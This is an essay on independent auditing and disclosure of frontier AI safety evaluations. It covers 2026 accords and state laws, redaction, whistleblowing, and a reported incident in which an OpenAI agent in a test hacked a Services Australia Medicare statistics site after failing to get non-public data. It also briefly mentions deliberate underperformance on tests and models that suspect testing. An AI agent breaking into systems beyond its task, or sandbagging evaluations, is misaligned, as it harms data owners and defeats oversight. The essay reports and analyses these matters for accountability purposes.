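Small budgets can mislead in the opposite direction. When AISI let models process ten times as much text in a cyber test, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A test with a small budget may therefore show only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's advice on this point goes against its narrow interest, since more thorough tests will tend to make its models look more dangerous.

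OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one version of their tests through Codex, its own coding tool. That is a reasonable minimum, because customers use Codex. It shouldn't become the only method, though, since evaluators should be free to test in ways the developer didn't suggest. The larger gap is that OpenAI's advice covers whether the test is sound, but not who should choose the tester, who should pay, or how much of the report the developer may remove.

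### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord provides for four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the company's board then receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

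*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also does not define an independent auditor, set a standard for the audit or require anyone to publish the results. The companies that need auditing will help decide what an audit is because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

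Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, called the accord's lack of a definition of "independent" a critical gap. She argued that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and that a firm that helped design a company's controls should not be trusted without question to judge them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited auditors would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the one-page document. Her case for accreditation needs more support, because accredited accountants approved Enron's books.

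Such interests are common in the debate. Brundage and colleagues include employees of outside evaluators and people from a company that sells insurance for AI. Law firms that explain new audit rules to the public also hope to advise the companies that must follow them.

### Illinois and California

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the annual audits begin only on 1 January 2028. They apply to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

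The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer. This presumably rules out owning shares but not being paid for the audit. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so officials will at least know that an audit took place and roughly what it found.

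The audit measures the company against its own safety framework. The law, *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026), requires the framework to cover subjects including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. But a developer that promises little on each subject can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Over time, cautious lawyers might respond to the audits by writing vaguer frameworks.

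The penalties are also small. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An AAL-2 audit would cost about the same, so a company that cared only about money might save nothing by hiring a thorough auditor instead of breaking the law once. Bad publicity would probably worry a company more than the fine.

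California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system for assessing AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) both list it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, it takes effect on 1 January and provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

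A voluntary system lets the companies with the most to hide stay out, though it can still be useful if customers, insurers or government buyers come to expect verification. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office lists four tasks for the new framework: setting up the verifiers, setting their requirements, consulting on standards and identifying good methods. The list includes no penalty for a developer that fails an assessment.

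| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; verification is voluntary | In use; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |
| Who appoints the auditor? | The company | The company | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company |
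| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | The state, and the public in redacted form | No publication duty among the framework's listed tasks | The EU's AI Office receives the developer's safety report in confidence |
| What follows from a bad one? | The committee should have the problem fixed | A possible fine if the company broke the law | No listed penalty | The Commission can order changes or withdrawal, or impose a fine |

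The company appoints the evaluator under all four systems. The European system has by far the strongest consequences, because a regulator with its own powers can act on what the evaluator finds. It also gives the company the strongest reason to prefer an evaluator who finds little.

### Too few evaluators

Audits on this scale may need more qualified people than exist. METR took part in all three of the main outside reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that companies have few evaluators to choose from. Companies large enough for Illinois law to cover can easily afford a million-dollar audit, so the price is not the main obstacle. But the people who could do the work can often earn more by building the models.

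Because of this shortage, the European code lets a developer go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it looks for one early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is understandable, since a harmless model might otherwise be held back because nobody was free to test it. But the developer is the first to decide whether an applicant is qualified, and it may be tempted to set a high standard.

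Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to find more auditors. Many university researchers have the right technical skills, could train as auditors, and might welcome the income. Large accounting or security firms could work with small specialist ones. Recent employees of AI companies could contribute to one technical part of an audit under someone else's direction. These ideas are sensible, but training takes time, and requiring more audits than the market can supply will lead to careless ones. Illinois allowed about eighteen months between the signing of its act and the first required audits, which is long enough to train some auditors but probably not to create a profession.

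### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reason to fear that an evaluator could leak their work. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with grey-box access might reconstruct a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An evaluator who learned how to defeat the model's filters would have information that criminals want. An evaluator who worked for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas between them.

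Other industries handle similar risks to company secrets with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. Companies considering a merger already show their secrets to selected outsiders who take no part in running the rival business. In AI, evaluators can study parts of a model through a controlled connection without holding a copy. Methods that hide each side's secrets from the other are more ambitious and less ready. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested one with Anthropic and AISI, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. They also note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen from them, so keeping evaluators out would not keep the secrets safe.

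Some of these protections weaken the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who works on the company's laptop, in its building and with an escort is unlikely to steal much, but the company may be able to see which files she opens, work out what she suspects and prepare its answer. It could also train its next model on her test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that the company can't watch, and a promise that it won't keep the questions or train on them.

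### Who checks the auditors?

After the Enron scandal, the United States addressed auditors' independence by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI, with standards that governments approve and salaries high enough to attract experts. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

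Hobbes's regress applies to such a board too, but a second check is still worth having. The board could have a different auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. If the two auditors disagreed, one of them would have to explain why. An auditor who knew this might happen would have a reason to be careful with every client, including the one that pays best.

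Auditors also need protection from the companies. A developer whose share price falls after a bad report might sue the auditor, which is probably a much smaller firm. Sensible auditors would then refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from such lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted practice. This protection has to be narrow, because an auditor who can never be sued for carelessness has less reason to be thorough.

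California's registry could become a modest version of this kind of oversight. A state that keeps a list of auditors can remove the bad ones, but it can identify them only by having someone repeat the audits.

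## How much of the evidence must the public be able to see?

An auditor who repeats another auditor's work can read confidential files that the public can't. For many AI safety claims, letting the public examine the evidence freely would mean publishing working attack methods or details of how a company trains its models. Hardly anyone wants that, so some evidence will stay secret, and readers need a way to judge whether the reason for secrecy is good.

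### Attackers, competitors and embarrassment

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, lets developers redact parts of the safety documents they must publish. The law firm ZwillGen says they may do this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Almost any passage about a dangerous model that would embarrass its developer involves at least one of these.

Some information would help an attacker, such as a prompt that defeats a model's filters or instructions for growing a pathogen. Withholding it takes little away from readers, because they don't need the prompt to understand that it worked eight times out of ten. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold rates, dates and decisions. For example, knowing that a safety team asked for two more weeks and didn't get them wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

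*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outside evaluators examine a closed model, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the work ends. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. Most of the seven risks come from giving evaluators access, not from publishing their reports. Reading a report doesn't give anyone a password that could be stolen or a way to tamper with the model. A report could still reveal how to get past a safeguard, but a company with good security reasons to control an evaluator's access may have none for cutting her conclusions.

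A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. Training methods fit this description, but the number of times a model failed a safety test usually doesn't. Trade secrecy is also a reason to keep information from rivals, not from a court, a regulator or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. When Anthropic cut material from METR's report, it could at least say that METR had seen the missing evidence.

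Officials and companies don't admit that they are withholding information because it is embarrassing, so readers have to infer the motive. Readers can ask whether the same official or company would withhold that kind of information if it were flattering. A company that advertises its model's score on a programming test can hardly call a bad score on a similar safety test a trade secret.

Who has already seen the information also matters. In July 2026 the White House gave AI companies draft voluntary standards for new models but had not published them by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The companies could therefore suggest changes to standards that would apply to them, but their critics could not. The draft may have contained something useful to foreign hackers, but the White House could have removed those passages and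 published the rest so that critics could comment too.

### Checking a claim that a model is below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer promises stricter safeguards for any model that can complete 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. It tries a new model on 50 such tasks, and the model completes six. In the system card, the developer reports that the model's 12% score is safely below the threshold.

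Fifty tasks is a small sample. If they are typical of a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 6% to 24%, so its true rate may well be above the threshold. A reader can calculate this interval from "six of 50" but not from "12%" or "below the threshold".

The reasons for the failures matter too. If the model refused ten of the 50 tasks, or the test software crashed on them, it completed six of the 40 it attempted, which is 15%, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. The number of attempts at each task can also change the result. A model that solves a task once in every 20 attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten, and a real attacker can try ten times.

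| What a sceptical reader needs | What it might reveal | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold, and the date the company set it | The company moved it after seeing the result | No |
| Which version it tested, and with which filters | The public is using a different model | Hardly |
| The number of tasks, attempts and successes | The result could be luck | No |
| The reasons for the failures | Refusals, crashes or deliberate underperformance | Rarely |
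| The tools, time and money the model had | A determined attacker could do better | A little |
| Staff objections, and a list of what the company cut | Someone in the company doubted the result | Rarely |
| The tasks and their solutions | Some tasks were faulty | Often, and future models might learn the answers |
| The full transcripts | The scoring was wrong, or the model suspected a test | Often |

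The developer could publish nearly everything in the first six rows. For the last two rows, an outsider could read a random sample of the transcripts in confidence and publish how many she would have scored differently.

Existing law requires less. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part. A summary could presumably meet this requirement without giving the number of tasks or explaining any failures.

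### From full publication to none

| Degree of openness | Errors that outsiders could catch | Errors they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Bad arithmetic, faulty tasks, wrong scores, a moved threshold | Tests that the company never ran or never recorded |
| Publication with redactions that a third party can contest | Bad arithmetic, a moved threshold, needless cuts | Faults in the hidden tasks, unless whoever reviews the cuts understands them |
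| A public summary, with the full report held by a regulator or legislature | Contradictions with other tests or with later incidents | Anything the holder overlooks or prefers not to raise |
| No publication | Very little until something goes wrong | Almost everything, including that anyone made a finding |

Contestable redactions suit most safety claims, because they keep details that would help an attacker secret without leaving the company or ministry to decide which details those are. Courts already handle such disputes under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people sue an agency that withholds documents they requested. Since a 1973 case, Vaughn v. Rosen, the agency has usually had to list what it is withholding and give a reason for each item, and the judge can read the documents in private. Critics can learn from the list what documents exist even before the judge rules,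 just as the families near the reactor could learn from a list of the ministry's gauges which gauges exist.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of material it has redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted original for five years. But only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so a reader who thinks a redaction is unnecessary can do little more than complain.

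If nobody can challenge what a government withholds, much of the evidence can stay hidden, as with the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A 2025 law forced the department to release about 3.5 million pages, many of them heavily redacted, but gave nobody a way to sue. About 2.5 million more pages remain unpublished. On 2 December 2026 Congress sent President Trump a second bill, which would let victims and state prosecutors sue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Senate Sends Epstein Files Act II To Trump Unanimously* (2026). The White House would not say whether he would sign it.

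If the public sees only a summary, how well the report is checked depends on the body that holds the full version. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that SB 53 has developers send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office has far more expertise in wildfires than in language models, so it may need help to notice that six out of 50 is an unreliable result. If the report is about the government's own conduct, a legislature is usually a better body to hold it, because the opposition has a reason to read it closely.

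Some tests, such as the US government's classified test of models' cyber abilities, may have to stay entirely secret, but the rules around them usually don't have to. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing its "trusted partners", and she wants its standards institute to publish some. That would let a company that was turned down see whether officials had followed their own rules, without revealing anything about the test.

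### Evidence that nobody volunteered

All four arrangements depend on someone handing over an honest report. Employees, independent researchers, journalists and legislators can sometimes get evidence that the company or ministry would have preferred to withhold.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They argue that the law would have given him little help, because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or another violation, and building a dangerous model may be legal.

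SB 53 partly fills this gap. Developers may not stop employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, or punish them for it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the people they may report to: the attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors and authorised investigators, but not journalists. Companies must also tell staff about these rights. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the law but welcomes some of its features, including this requirement.

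The main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Suppose one of them knows that the company ran the hacking test three times and reported only the lowest score. She could probably report a violation, because the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the card is accurate but she thinks the model is dangerous, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that it risks a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

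Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar for protection, covering people, including contractors and former employees, who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

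Another bill could weaken the state protections before the federal ones exist. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish safety information and submit to outside verification, but would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

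Even under a good law, an employee dismissed after raising concerns may still have to argue about the employer's motives. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Whistleblowers may have grudges, so outsiders should be similarly cautious about their allegations and give more weight to the documents they bring.

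Researchers can test a model already on sale without an inside source, but they need legal protection. Developers' terms of use usually forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so a researcher who checks whether the filters work may lose her account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on harmful answers rather than security flaws. A later administration can also withdraw it. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on harmful answers from the copyright law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that the companies' own rules were the real obstacle. Researchers have asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tests in good faith and first reports dangerous findings privately. A law would be better, because a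 company that makes such a promise can also decide who has met its conditions.

Freedom-of-information laws apply to governments but not private companies. In Britain, someone could ask AISI's department, DSIT, for the logs supporting the statement that agents strayed in ten runs. DSIT could refuse on grounds such as national security, and the requester could then appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can order publication. Secrets that developers share with officials generally stay protected. Under SB 53, the incident reports and risk assessments that companies send to the state of California are exempt from its public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents.

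Legislatures can demand documents and question witnesses in public if a majority wants to. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, Lau and colleagues report. But President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to a notice printed beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Some AI developers are contractors, so if Congress asked one about a model that an agency had bought, the White House could prepare its defence before Congress received an answer.

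### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme the agency runs. It read some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

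The breach became public about two weeks after OpenAI reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts".

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have shared what it knew sooner, even if the information was incomplete, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when asked why the company had emailed a generic inbox instead of a minister, he said staff had treated the matter as a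 technical one.

He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This was at least as awkward for Services Australia, which had not noticed for twelve weeks that a stranger had been running commands on its server. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* describes no questions to the agency about its security or its delay. The committee's chair belonged to the governing Labor party, although opposition and independent members sat with her and could have asked.

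The government's delay became public seven weeks later, on 23 November, when the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts at the request of Fatima Payman, a senator who had left Labor in 2024. The government's part of this table comes from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Delay | Whose delay it was | Length |
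|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed | Up to eight weeks |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email | OpenAI | At least four weeks |
| From the email to someone reading it | Services Australia | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to taking the site offline | Services Australia | More than five days |
| From the email to telling the prime minister's office | Services Australia and its minister's office | Nine days |
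| From the email to telling the public | The government and OpenAI | About two weeks |

OpenAI's delay was worse, because it already knew what its agent had done, while the agency still had to check. But the government's delay also mattered, because the hole stayed open for five days after the warning arrived.

The documents also show that on 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Security teams often agree on when to announce a flaw so that they can repair it first, and his staff were still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. But the site had been offline for three days, so news of the breach could no longer help anyone attack it. That morning, the minister's staff had also written to the security head about whether OpenAI would go public. Security and embarrassment both seem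 to have played a part.

Ministers were also a little too reassuring. When the breach became public, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the institute whose non-public data the agent had just tried and failed to get, though Marles may not have known that yet.

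The government set up a taskforce to investigate the hack, and it is also judging for itself whether its procedures and computer systems were good enough. The October hearing examined OpenAI properly and in public, but Australians learned about their government's conduct mainly because a senator asked for the documents. The committee now has what it needs to question the agency as closely as it questioned Kwon.

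The prospect of being questioned already had some effect. On 19 September someone in the minister's office suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's head was in touch with the agency the same day.

### When publication backfires

People will misread some of the published evidence. A newspaper could report that a new model succeeds in one of every eight hacking attempts without mentioning that the developer had switched off its filters. Readers might fear a product whose filters would have blocked those attempts, or buy a worse one from a company that published nothing. Printing the test conditions beside the number helps, though the MMR scare shows that careful explanations don't always persuade people. Secrecy doesn't offer much protection either, because leaked numbers usually come without an explanation.

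A more serious objection is that companies might test less if they have to publish the results. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misbehaving agents, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. This led to a public rebuke in Sydney. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites, but a company that had never searched could also have truthfully said that it knew of none.

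A duty to report incidents should therefore include a duty to say how thoroughly the company searched for them, and the penalties should be heavier for hiding an incident than for finding one. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said that OpenAI had since told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, so in at least that case, faster disclosure followed public criticism.

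Fear of publicity could still lead a company to choose easy tests or drop the ones that go badly. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, and many journals will publish a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. An AI developer could likewise publish its planned safety tests before running them. Readers could then compare that list with the system card and ask for any missing results.
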